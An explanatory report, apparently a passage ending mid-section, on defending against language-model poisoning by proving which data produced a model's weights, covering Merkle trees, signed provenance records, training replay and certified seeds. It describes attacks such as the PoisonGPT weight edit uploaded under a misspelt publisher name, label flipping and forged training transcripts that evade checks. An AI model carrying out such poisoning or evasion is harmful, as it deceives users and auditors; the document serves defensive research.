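# Verifiably linking training data to model weights as a defence against model poisoning

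## Poisoned models and the claim a data-to-weights link makes

Model poisoning is any covert change that makes an artificial intelligence (AI) model misbehave. An attacker can tamper with the data used to train the model or directly change its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. The weights are most of what a user gets when downloading a model, and nothing in the file shows where they came from. A data-to-weights link is evidence, which a third party can check, that stated data and no other data produced a given set of weights. How hard it is to produce such evidence, and how much poisoning it would stop, both depend on how training works.

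### How data becomes weights

A language model is in essence a very long formula. It takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one, and the weights are the adjustable numbers in the formula. They start out random. The trainer runs a batch of text through the formula, measures how badly it predicted the tokens that actually came next (this measure is the loss), and uses calculus to find the direction in which each weight would have to move for the loss to fall a little. Every weight then moves a small step in that direction, and the next batch starts from the new weights. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write one such update as

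θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

where θᵢ stands for the weights before update i, dᵢ for the batch of data, and sᵢ for some running averages that the update rule f carries from one step to the next. Training is this line, repeated many thousands of times. Now and then the trainer saves a copy of the weights, a checkpoint, and the last checkpoint is the model.

The model Open-1B, which the company Gensyn released in September 2026 with all its data and checkpoints, gives an idea of the scale of training. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens of text. Training took 80,957 updates, most of them on about 4.7 million tokens each, and used 48 Nvidia H100 chips for 27.8 days. The model is small by current standards, but each token still helped change more than a billion weights slightly, and later tokens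 changed the same weights again.

Nobody can read the training text back out of the weights because most of it is not there, as a rough calculation shows. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits based on this and one other estimate. At 3.6 bits per weight, Open-1B could hold some 5.8 billion bits, or about a seventieth of a bit for each token of training text. The text would need about 3.7 bits per token even if it were compressed using Open-1B's own predictions. That is roughly 250 times what the weights could hold, so the conclusion stands even if the capacity estimate is off by a factor of two or three.

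Traces of the training data do survive in the weights. Models repeat some passages word for word, and *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) lists established techniques for testing whether a given example was in the training set or inferring the set's general properties. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares the weights from before and after a round of further training (fine-tuning) to estimate the proportions of different kinds of text used. For BERT, a small older model, the average error in each category's share was 0.046, compared with 0.154 for guessing equal shares, but the categories had to be known beforehand. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) searched public web text for documents that would have moved the weights in the same way as the original data. A news classifier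 trained on the selected documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random documents and an expert benchmark of 88%. The selected documents were stand-ins for the originals, which is a warning that different data can lead to much the same model.

Asking a strong AI model to read the weights directly has given mixed results. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small text models, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Latin letters and one on English. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs. In the earlier study that Kundu was repeating, GPT-6 Astra named the right language in all six attempts, but the study had no controls for lucky guessing. Even a correct answer gives only the language of the training data, which is far less than a list of documents. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a poisoner may need only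 a few documents. No technique of this kind could rule out a few extra documents in the training data.

### Poison in the data and poison in the weights

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that ordinary training builds the misbehaviour into the weights. In weight editing, the attacker directly changes some of the weights of a model that has already been trained. Either method can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase in the user's request. A defender may find poisoned data by inspecting the dataset, but this cannot reveal a weight edit, which leaves the dataset unchanged.

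The best-known example of an edit is *PoisonGPT*, a 2023 demonstration by Huynh and Hardouin at the security startup Mithril Security. They changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person to set foot on the moon. They used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a published method for changing single facts in a model by altering only one matrix of weights in one layer.

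They then uploaded the result to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of "EleutherAI". According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not mention the edit. People downloaded the model over 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, and Huynh thought that most of them knew what they were getting. The misspelt name is the less worrying part, because Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's own administrators upload under the real name. A publisher with a good reputation could release an edited model under its own name.

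Huynh and Hardouin tested the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a standard benchmark for toxic language, and the models' accuracy differed by 0.1%. This result alone is weak evidence, since nobody would expect a toxicity test to detect a false claim about the moon. The stronger argument is that a benchmark score is an average over a fixed list of questions, so an edit that changes one answer moves the score only if that question, or a closely related one, is on the list. The attacker can choose a fact the list doesn't cover.

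Forensic methods have improved since then. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, trained a model to identify the planted answer from the edited matrix. It was 97.6% accurate for ROME edits to GPT-J-6B, the method and model used in PoisonGPT, and a related technique restored the original answer in up to 80% of cases. The approach works because such an edit leaves the planted answer far too prominent in the matrix. It covers known editing methods, and there is no reason to expect the same mark in a model that learned its misbehaviour through ordinary training on poisoned text.

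Mithril Security had a tool to sell for certifying where models come from, and Hugging Face described the affair to Vice as an advertisement. But Hugging Face agreed with Mithril about the problem, and wanted training data to be openly documented and "verifiably connected to the model".

### Why retraining does not settle the matter

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way for governments to monitor large training runs, gives four reasons why retraining a model from the published data and code and comparing the results fails as a check. Developers will not want to hand over their data and settings. Retraining takes as much compute as the original run. Hardware noise makes two honest runs produce different weights. And a dishonest developer may have prepared a false account of the training that ends at exactly the right weights.

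Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) note in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that audited every model this way would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

Hardware noise arises because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1000, the result rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1000 plus 0.8 rounds to 1001. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most training runs, split long sums over thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips combine the lanes' results in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) traces the differences both to software, where programs order the operations differently, and to hardware, where the units that multiply matrices follow their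 own, apparently undocumented, conventions for adding numbers and storing intermediate results.

Each discrepancy is minute, but training amplifies it. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical networks with all other randomness removed, and disturbed one network in each pair. Early in training, a tiny change to a single weight was enough to make the two networks end up clearly different, though sensitivity to such changes fades quickly as training goes on. Someone who reruns the declared training therefore misses the published weights whether the original run was honest or included a little undeclared poison, and cannot distinguish the two cases by the mismatch alone.

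Donaghy and colleagues removed this noise when training Open-1B by forcing every sum into one fixed order on all hardware. Anyone can therefore repeat a training step on quite different machines and get the same result to the last bit. Earlier writers had considered the noise unavoidable. Huynh and Hardouin thought exact replication practically impossible, and Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, still described weights as generally non-reproducible. The method is slow, as ordinary software trained the same design about five times as fast on the same six-machine cluster. Checking a whole training run also still means repeating all of its computation, which Donaghy and colleagues hope to spread over many volunteers who each check a few steps.

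### Hashes, commitments and the formal definition

Work on the problem usually involves a prover, who makes a claim about a training run, and a verifier, who checks it. Shavit assumes that the prover is willing to cheat, but only with a good chance of appearing honest. The verifier therefore does not need certainty, and a high risk of detection may be enough to deter cheating.

Their basic tool is the hash, a short string that a public formula computes from a file of any length. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. Liu and Sharma state this last property as an assumption, and most other work in the area relies on it too. A prover who publishes the hash of a dataset commits to that dataset. The hash does not disclose the data, but if the prover later produces the dataset, anyone can recompute the hash and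 check whether anything in it has changed. Shavit would also use hashes for weights. A chip would record the hash of whatever weights are in its memory at a random moment, and the prover would later have to supply weights that match.

A hash comparison with EleutherAI's own file would have exposed PoisonGPT immediately to any user who made one, because the two files differed. But it could not have shown what data produced the original. Similarly, a prover can commit to a clean dataset and to weights trained on a dirty one, and both commitments will be valid. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system in which the developer commits to the data and the weights, then proves that training on that data produced those weights. This proof is needed to link the two commitments, and it accounts for most of the difficulty.

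Shavit's proposal supplied the object that such a proof is about, the training transcript. It consists of the settings of the run (M), the training data in the order of use (D) and the checkpoints saved along the way (W). Shavit asked for a protocol under which a verifier would accept only the original transcript, settings included, and left the problem open. Choi and colleagues narrowed it to the data and called the result Proof-of-Training-Data. In their definition an honest prover follows an agreed training procedure P on an ordered dataset D∗ with settings M∗, and obtains the final weights W∗ along with supporting evidence J∗:

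(W∗, J∗) = P(D∗, M∗, c₁)

The term c₁ is the hardware noise, which nobody controls. The verifier runs a checking procedure V, with some random choices c₂ of its own, and must nearly always accept the truth:

Pr( V(D∗, M∗, J∗, W∗, c₂) = 1 ) ≥ 1 − δ₁

Here 1 stands for "accept", and δ₁ is a probability far below one half. A dishonest prover is any feasible procedure A that starts with full knowledge of the real run, makes random choices c₃, and puts out a false account of the same weights:

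(D, M, J) = A(D∗, M∗, J∗, W∗, c₃), with D ≠ D∗

The verifier must nearly always reject it, with δ₂ again far below one half:

Pr( V(D, M, J, W∗) = 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ₂

Verification accepts the true account of where the weights came from and rejects every account that names different data. The dishonest prover may use more computing power on the deception than the original training took. Earlier research on proving ownership of a model excluded opponents with that much computing power.

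Choi and colleagues derive two conditions from this. Uniqueness means the prover cannot find a second dataset that would produce the same weights with honest training. Without further rules, a prover could easily violate this by declaring that the "random" starting weights already equalled W∗, so a protocol has to restrict where training may start. Faithfulness means the verifier can detect made-up checkpoints that training on the declared data could never have produced.

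Choi and colleagues could not fully meet their own definition. It counts two datasets as different if they differ in a single document, but they concede that a check using much less compute than training will almost certainly miss a difference of a few documents. The cases that matter most for preventing poisoning are inserted backdoors and small changes to the weights, and they acknowledge that their tests, which they tried on small language models, cannot yet detect either.

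### Three claims

A developer who says that a model "comes from" a certain dataset may mean any of three things:

1. The declared data went into the model.
2. Nothing else went into it.
3. The data is harmless.

Proof that the declared data was used in training does not rule out a poisoned model, because a trainer can use every document on the list and add a few poisoned ones that are not on it. Liu and Sharma make this objection to tests that look for signs of memorisation, which can show that a model has learned the declared text but not that it was trained on nothing else.

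The straightforward way to show that nothing undeclared went into the weights is to account for every training step. If each update starts from exactly the weights the previous one produced, and follows from a declared batch by the declared rule, there can be no extra batch and no edit like PoisonGPT's. Liu and Sharma therefore want to show that a stated stream of inputs trained the model "with no undeclared updates". This is a strict requirement, because in a run like Open-1B's, a single unexamined update out of 80,957 could in principle introduce a malicious change.

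Even a perfect link between a dataset and a set of weights cannot show that the data is harmless, because the link holds just as well for a bad dataset as for a good one. Open-1B's training mix contains about 332 million documents, mostly web pages. If an attacker planted text in some of those pages before Gensyn's sources collected them, an audit would confirm to the last bit that the model trained on the attacker's text. Donaghy and colleagues accept this limit for biases, which they think an audit can reveal but not remove. Aguirre and Millet are less consistent. They write at one point that a verifier could attest that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but then correctly list the detection of poisoned models and datasets among the things their project has yet to address.

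Even with a link, somebody still has to examine the data. Without one, the developer can hand over a clean dataset that has little to do with the model, and even the most careful examination of it would prove nothing about the weights.

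## Signed records of the training data

The simplest evidence a developer can offer about a model's data is a signed record. The developer commits to the dataset with a hash, signs the hash, and records it with the hash of the finished weights. This takes almost no computation compared with training. It protects the data and the weights from tampering by other people, but they still have to trust the developer's claim that this data produced these weights.

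### One hash for a billion documents

A developer could hash the whole dataset as one long file, but anyone who wanted to check a single document would then need the entire file. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. The developer hashes each document, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and carries on until a single hash, the root, remains. For eight documents, with H as the hash function, the levels are:

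h₁ = H(document 1), …, h₈ = H(document 8)

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), h₅₆ = H(h₅, h₆), h₇₈ = H(h₇, h₈)

h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄), h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈)

root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

A change to any document changes its hash and every hash above it, including the root.

Suppose an auditor knows the root and wants to check whether document 3 is in the dataset. The developer sends document 3 and the hashes h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈, but none of the other seven documents. The auditor hashes document 3 to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ to get h₁₂₃₄, and combines that with h₅₆₇₈. If the result equals the root, document 3 is in the tree, because nobody can feasibly find a different document that leads to the same root.

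Doubling the dataset adds only one hash to the proof. For a dataset of a billion documents, the proof needs about 30 hashes, since 2³⁰ is roughly 1.07 billion. With the common hash function SHA-256, these take up less than a kilobyte. For Open-1B's 332 million documents, the proof would need 29 hashes.

The developer also has to decide what each hash at the bottom of the tree should cover. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) built a tree for about 9,600 sound recordings of road vehicles, where each bottom hash covers a recording, the features computed from it and its label. Leaving out the labels would have been a serious gap, because relabelling just 48 recordings of trucks as cars made the classifier in Dahme's tests mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Dahme's defence recomputes the root before training and stops if it has changed.

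This catches any label changed after the developer builds the tree. But Dahme also worries about a compromised labelling contractor, who could change labels before then. The root would then commit to the false labels, and this check would not catch them.

### Proving that a document is absent

To prove that a document is not in the dataset, the developer needs a tree whose bottom hashes are in numerical order. Suppose the eight documents had the two-digit hashes 08, 17, 29, 42, 56, 63, 77 and 91, and a publisher asks whether the dataset contains an article whose hash is 50. The developer proves that 42 is in fourth place and 56 in fifth. There is no place between them, so 50 is not in the tree. For a billion documents, the two proofs together need at most about 60 hashes.

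The argument fails if the hashes in the tree are out of order, since a developer could hide 50 after 91. Someone therefore has to check the order of the whole list of hashes once, though they don't need to see the documents. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the list is in order without revealing the hashes.

A more basic weakness is that hashes match only exact copies. If someone adds a full stop to the article, its hash might become 83. The developer can then train on the altered copy and truthfully prove that 50 is absent, although the model learns practically the same thing from either version. Standardising spaces and capital letters before hashing would catch the most trivial changes, but not a reworded sentence. Proof of absence can therefore rule out an exact copy of a known poisoned file, but not a variant of it. Honest processing can also prevent a match, because extracting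 the text from a web page changes it, so the site owner's copy may have a different hash.

Sorting also discards the order in which the model saw the documents, and that order matters for security. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* warns that an attacker can poison a model by tampering with the order of the data or its division into training and test sets. (C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, maintains a standard for attaching signed histories to photos and videos.) A developer who wants to prove that a document is absent and also commit to the order needs two trees, one sorted and one in training order.

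### Tying the data to the weights

The developer signs the root with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key made the signature and that the root has not changed since. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) describes a way to extend this to the weights. One signed record holds the root, the number of documents and tokens, and statements about licences and screening for poison. A second holds the hash of the weights and the hash of the first record. Further records cover compressed versions of the model, the servers that run it and each answer it gives, so a user could in principle follow the hashes from an answer back to the training data.

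Sharif's document is an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit such a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one. The first version, dated 31 March 2026, was set to expire on 2 October 2026.

Sharif describes the result as an unbroken chain of cryptographic evidence, which is accurate for the records but not for the training. Verifying the whole chain means checking signatures and comparing hashes, so a developer who trained on one dataset and recorded the root of another would pass every step. The screening entry has the same weakness. Sharif's sample record names a general method and reports zero flagged documents, which is too little information for anyone to repeat the screening.

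The record is stronger evidence if the developer publishes the root before training starts, because the developer then cannot pick a dataset afterwards to suit the finished weights, as the dishonest prover in Choi and colleagues' definition can. A signature alone is weaker evidence of timing, because its date comes from the signer's own clock. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, a 2021 Microsoft paper by Stokes, England and Kane, describes a suitable public ledger. Every dataset, piece of training software and model gets a signed list of hashes, and the ledger preserves the order in which these lists appeared.

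The Microsoft system, VAMP, adapted an earlier one for authenticating news photos and videos, and C2PA's guidance draws on it. The paper's title overstates what VAMP can do. The system detects changes made after a dataset's creator signs it, but a dataset poisoned before signing would pass every check.

### What a full record holds

The same documents can produce quite different weights if the trainer changes the order, the code or the settings, so a root alone is not enough. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list what a record of training should include:

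- **Data:** the name, version and hash of each dataset, and the rules for sampling from it.
- **Code:** the training scripts and their exact versions.
- **Settings:** the update rule, learning rate, batch size and random seeds.
- **Environment:** the software libraries, chips and drivers.
- **The run:** its start and end times, and hashes of its logs and output.

Raw web pages usually go through several rounds of filtering, duplicate removal and file conversion before they become the final dataset. A full record includes the code used for each step and the hashes of the data before and after it. Many of these steps give the same result every time, so an auditor with the raw data can rerun them and compare hashes. The data processing is much easier to check than the training.

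VAMP records such steps with pointers from each object to the objects it came from. C2PA calls the earlier objects ingredients, so the ingredients of a fine-tuned model are the base model and the fine-tuning data. C2PA also suggests a separate record for each checkpoint, with the previous checkpoint and the training data as its ingredients. These records are close to a signed training transcript, but they include no evidence that training on the data would turn one checkpoint into the next.

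### Formats and their status

Two established software security tools, in-toto and Sigstore, provide much of what is needed to sign records of training data. In-toto is a format for statements that identify files by their hashes and make a claim about them. Sigstore signs such statements with short-lived certificates tied to the signer's identity, so there is no long-lived key to steal. OpenSSF Model Signing (OpenSSF, 2025), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, combines the two to sign a list of all the model's files and their hashes.

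This is the most mature of the formats for AI models. Nvidia has used it to sign every model in its public catalogue since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. So far the format covers the model and not the data. Mihai Maruseac, who heads OpenSSF's AI working group, said in July on the foundation's podcast, *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), that signing datasets was still only planned. At the time, version 1.1 was out and 1.2 was due soon.

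Version 2 is meant to gather all the signed statements about a model into one file, but its design was still under discussion. The initial proposal gives each statement its own line, and Maruseac pointed out that someone could delete a line. A user who finds no record of a training step therefore can't tell whether the step never happened or its record was deleted.

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, including its datasets, base models and software. CycloneDX is a published format for these lists, and Tan and colleagues use version 1.6, which supports machine learning. The main alternative, SPDX, is an international standard for listing software components. C2PA notes that SPDX 2.3 files are not signed, so an attacker can alter the hashes inside them. Signing the list solves that problem but does not reveal whether the developer left something out. C2PA's guidance on AI,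 which accompanies version 2.2 of its specification, does not yet cover models that work in combination.

These records are most useful to an honest developer after an attack. Maruseac describes a planned use of GUAC, an OpenSSF tool that collects signed records and traces how models and datasets depend on one another. If a dataset turns out to be bad, the tool could list every model trained on it. Maruseac's example is outdated data, but the same search would work for poisoned data.

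### What a signature establishes

CoSAI's paper, which its board approved in September 2025 as guidance and not as a standard, recommends basing trust on what it calls the claimant model. The producer of an AI model signs claims about it, and users decide whether to believe that producer. If a claim turns out to be false, they can trust the producer less in future.

Anyone can test a signed claim that a file has a certain hash by hashing the file. But when the claim is that a certain process turned certain data into a model, the signature establishes only who made the claim and that its wording has not changed since, not that the training happened as stated.

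Fear of losing trust deters lying only if someone is likely to discover the lie, and signatures do little to make discovery more likely. A false claim about training data could go unnoticed indefinitely, because neither reading the weights nor ordinary retraining would expose it.

Signatures work much better against someone who tampers with an honest developer's model. Google (2023) argued that signatures would make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, since the altered model would either fail the check or be traced to whoever signed it. CoSAI considers the risk of a distributor altering the model completely eliminated, but that is true only for users who check the signature and know whose name to expect. PoisonGPT was published under the name "EleuterAI", a misspelling of "EleutherAI", and a valid signature from that name would not have helped a user who overlooked the missing letter.

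CoSAI recommends signing a model both when training ends and when it is published, because an insider could alter it in between. A signed record also commits the developer to one account, which a whistleblower or a court could later compare with internal files. Chips that sign records of what they ran would reduce reliance on the developer's honesty.

### A gate that acts on the evidence

Records are of little use unless someone checks them before using a model. Tan and colleagues propose a "promotion gate", an automatic check that a model must pass before an organisation fine-tunes or deploys it. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and in-toto statements, and scans the files for malicious code. It can also use warnings from tools that monitor the model as it runs. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the reasons.

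In one example, a team downloads a model from a public site. The files are unsigned and in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing, such as a signature or a safer file format. If the organisation then loads the model in isolation and the model tries to contact an outside server, the gate may block it altogether.

The proposal is a four-page position paper with a plan for testing and no results yet. It sensibly quarantines models of unknown origin by default. However, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that scanning files cannot reliably find subtle backdoors, so a backdoored model with complete records, a trusted signature and clean scans could pass. Their planned measure of coverage is also generous, because it counts the steps of an attack at which at least one rule triggers, and a rule can trigger without stopping the attack.

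### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers must name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources, including private datasets, user data and text written by other AI models. For data they collected from the web themselves, they must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

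The form leaves out most of what someone investigating poisoning would want to know. Providers do not have to list individual documents or give the exact mix of sources. They report the amount of text as one of three bands. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Open-1B would share it with a model trained on 25 times as much text. A few poisoned pages on a minor website would never appear. This is unsurprising, since the summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights.

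The law does not require proof either. The template has no field for a hash of the data or the weights, and it identifies the model only by name and version. Providers must report in "good faith", and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, may check whether they have filled in the template correctly. But the notice rules out "checks whether specific content has been used or not".

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Later that month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries. A company that gives a false or misleading reply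 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This makes lying more expensive than under CoSAI's claimant model, but the regulator still has to detect the lie.

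## Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

A signed record commits a trainer to a claim about how a model was trained. A verifier can check the claim by repeating part of the training, a method known as replay. The verifier loads a checkpoint from the middle of the run, trains on the batches that the trainer claims came next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned replay into a protocol.

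### Proof-of-Learning

Jia and colleagues designed their protocol to help the owner of a stolen model prove who had trained it, and to help companies that spread training over other people's computers catch workers who return made-up results. They did not design it to stop poisoning. Cheats in both of those situations are trying to save computing power, so the protocol only has to ensure that forging a record takes at least as much computing power as honest training. A poisoner may well be willing to use more computing power than honest training takes.

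The prover gives the verifier checkpoints saved every k steps, a list of the data points in each batch, hashes of those data points, and the training settings. The hashes commit the prover to the data, which can stay private until the verifier asks for particular batches.

The verifier first examines the starting weights. If they are supposed to be random, the verifier uses a statistical test to compare them with the distribution the prover claims to have drawn them from. In one experiment, an image classifier's weights failed this test after seven training steps on average, when the classifier was still barely better than guessing. If the run started from an existing model, the prover needs a record for that model as well, and so on back to a random start. The verifier then measures how far the weights moved in each segment between two checkpoints, and replays the segments with the largest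 movements in each pass through the data. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest updates tend to be small, so a forger who takes shortcuts will probably leave a large jump somewhere.

The verifier has to work segment by segment because hardware noise builds up over a run. Jia and colleagues measured this on two image classifiers trained for 78,000 steps each, using the distance between two independently trained models as their unit. When they repeated the smaller classifier's whole run with the same starting weights and the same batches, it ended 0.955 units from the original, almost as far as an unrelated model. Repeating a single step gave an error of about 0.001 units. The training software's deterministic settings reduced the smaller classifier's whole-run error to 0.569 units but did not help the larger classifier. Saving one checkpoint per pass through the data, as many developers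 already do, kept the error well below one unit.

### How close is close enough

Since even an honest replay misses slightly, the verifier needs a tolerance. In the version of the test that Choi and colleagues use, Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of segment i, and Ŵᵢ is what the verifier gets by training from Wᵢ₋₁ on the declared batches. The normalised reproduction error is

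eᵢ = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [ ½ ( ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ ) ]

where the double bars stand for straight-line distance, taken over all the weights at once. The top of the fraction is the gap between the two end points, and the bottom is the average distance that the weights travelled. The segment passes if the error stays below a tolerance ε for nearly all draws of the hardware noise. If both versions travel 10 units and finish 0.1 units apart, the error is 0.01. It can never exceed 2, because the gap between the end points cannot be longer than the two journeys added together.

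The original protocol compared the plain gap with a fixed tolerance, and in 2022 other researchers produced forged transcripts that passed. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that these forgeries exploited the fixed tolerance. When two recorded checkpoints are closer together than the tolerance, a replay that hardly moves the weights will pass, whatever data the prover declares. Dividing the gap by the distance the weights moved removes this weakness. If the recorded weights moved a tiny distance and the declared training would not have moved them at all, the gap equals that distance, and the error is 2 however small the distance was. The forgeries also required the prover to know the tolerance in advance, and they failed when the checkpoints were close together.

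The right tolerance depends on the hardware, the model, the settings and the number of steps between checkpoints, so verifiers usually measure it. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking the integrity of training, the verifier replays segments of their own training run and sets the tolerance to the largest error multiplied by a safety margin.

The rule for choosing segments was also flawed, because if the verifier always replays the segments where the weights moved most, a prover can work out beforehand which segments won't be checked. *SciCheck* draws segments at random, using randomness made public only after the prover has committed to the checkpoints. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) combines the two approaches for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. Its auditor ranks the steps by how much the loss changed and how far the weights moved, then draws some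 checks at random from the most unusual steps and the rest from the whole run.

The benefit depends on the type of cheating. When Xia and colleagues altered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, 9 of the 15 altered steps landed in the unusual group, compared with only 1 of 15 when they skipped updates. They then calculated how many checks would give a 90% chance of hitting an altered step. The guided audit took 49% and 67% less time than purely random checks for two learning-rate changes, but 38% more for skipped updates that had left no unusual values. These calculations relied on knowing where the altered steps were, which a real auditor would not know. The company being audited also reports the values used in the ranking, so it could smooth them.

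### A seed that depends on the data

Replay shows that the declared data leads from one checkpoint to the next. The uniqueness condition in Choi and colleagues' definition also requires that no other dataset would do so equally well, and replay does not show this. A dishonest prover might choose supposedly random starting weights that are close to the desired result, or invent or reorder data so that each update moves the weights towards that result. The statistical test on starting weights is too loose to prevent the first method.

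Choi and colleagues therefore take the starting weights and the order of the data out of the prover's hands. The prover must compute a certified seed from the dataset:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand )

Here d₁ to dₐ are the documents, H is a hash function, ∘ means joining the values end to end, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the prover may choose. One public formula turns s into the starting weights, and another turns it into the order of the documents. The last documents in that order stay out of training and serve as the validation set, so the prover cannot choose that set either.

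Suppose a prover has trained on a poisoned dataset and wants to declare a version with one document changed. Changing even one bit of that document changes the seed s. The new seed gives different starting weights and an unrelated order for the whole dataset, so the recorded checkpoints, which followed the old order, will not fit. The prover can try other values of s_rand to recover the old order, but there are only about 4.3 billion of them, and even 100 documents can be arranged in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways.

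The seed also makes it hard to design a document that pushes the weights in a chosen direction. The designer would have to know the weights at the point when training reaches the document, but those weights depend on the seed, and the seed depends on the document. Choi and colleagues note that a document with the same effect on almost any weights would avoid this problem, though nobody knows how to make one.

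Their case for the starting weights is less firm. They argue informally that large networks have a great many equivalent end points that lie far apart, so a random start is very unlikely to lead to any particular one. They point out that this argument fails for some simple models, which reach the same weights from any start. The seed also requires the data to exist before training. Large instalments of data can each have their own seed, but the method does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data is not known in advance.

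The verifier can check the seed using only the hashes of the documents, but still has to establish, without replaying every segment, that the model was trained on those documents in that order.

### Traces of recent training

Choi and colleagues found a much cheaper test. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen, and the advantage is greatest immediately after training on that text. They measure it with a memorisation score for a document d and weights W:

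M(d, W) = average loss on the validation documents − loss on d

The useful quantity is the jump in this score over a segment:

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

For example, if the average validation loss before the segment is 3.30 and the loss on one document is 3.31, the document's score is −0.01. If the values after the segment are 3.28 and 3.18, the score is 0.10. This rise of 0.11 suggests that the document was part of the segment. Losses vary for many reasons, so one document is weak evidence, but an average over a sample is much more reliable.

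On average, the scores peaked at the first checkpoint after the segment containing the documents and then slowly declined. This held for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and for Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI published with the exact order of the training data. The effect was clearer in larger models. By the end of training, it had almost faded in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million weights, but was still clear in the one with a billion. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, whose own method is described below, object that the test relies on temporary overfitting, which may not always occur.

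To check the order, the verifier finds the median jump over the whole training set and counts how many of the documents declared for a segment are above it. If the declared order is false, each document has an even chance of being above the median. With 100 documents, 70 or more would be above it only about once in 25,000 tries. The test can show which segment a document belongs to, but not its position within the segment.

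A related calculation limits how much declared data the trainer could have skipped. The verifier finds the level below which the lowest 10% of jumps among validation documents fall. Documents that the model trained on should rarely be that low. If the trainer secretly skipped a fraction κ of the segment, the skipped documents should behave like validation documents, so

share of segment below the level = (1 − κ) × share of trained documents below it + κ × share of validation documents below it

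The first term on the right cannot be negative. Dropping it and rearranging gives

κ ≤ share of segment below the level / share of validation documents below it

If 2% of the segment's documents fall below the level, the trainer skipped at most about 20% of the segment. A high limit gives the verifier a reason to replay the segment, though it does not prove that anything is missing.

### The GPT-2 experiments

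Choi and colleagues tested these tools on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, slightly less than one pass through the dataset. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments of roughly 490 million tokens each. They then simulated several ways a dishonest prover could cheat.

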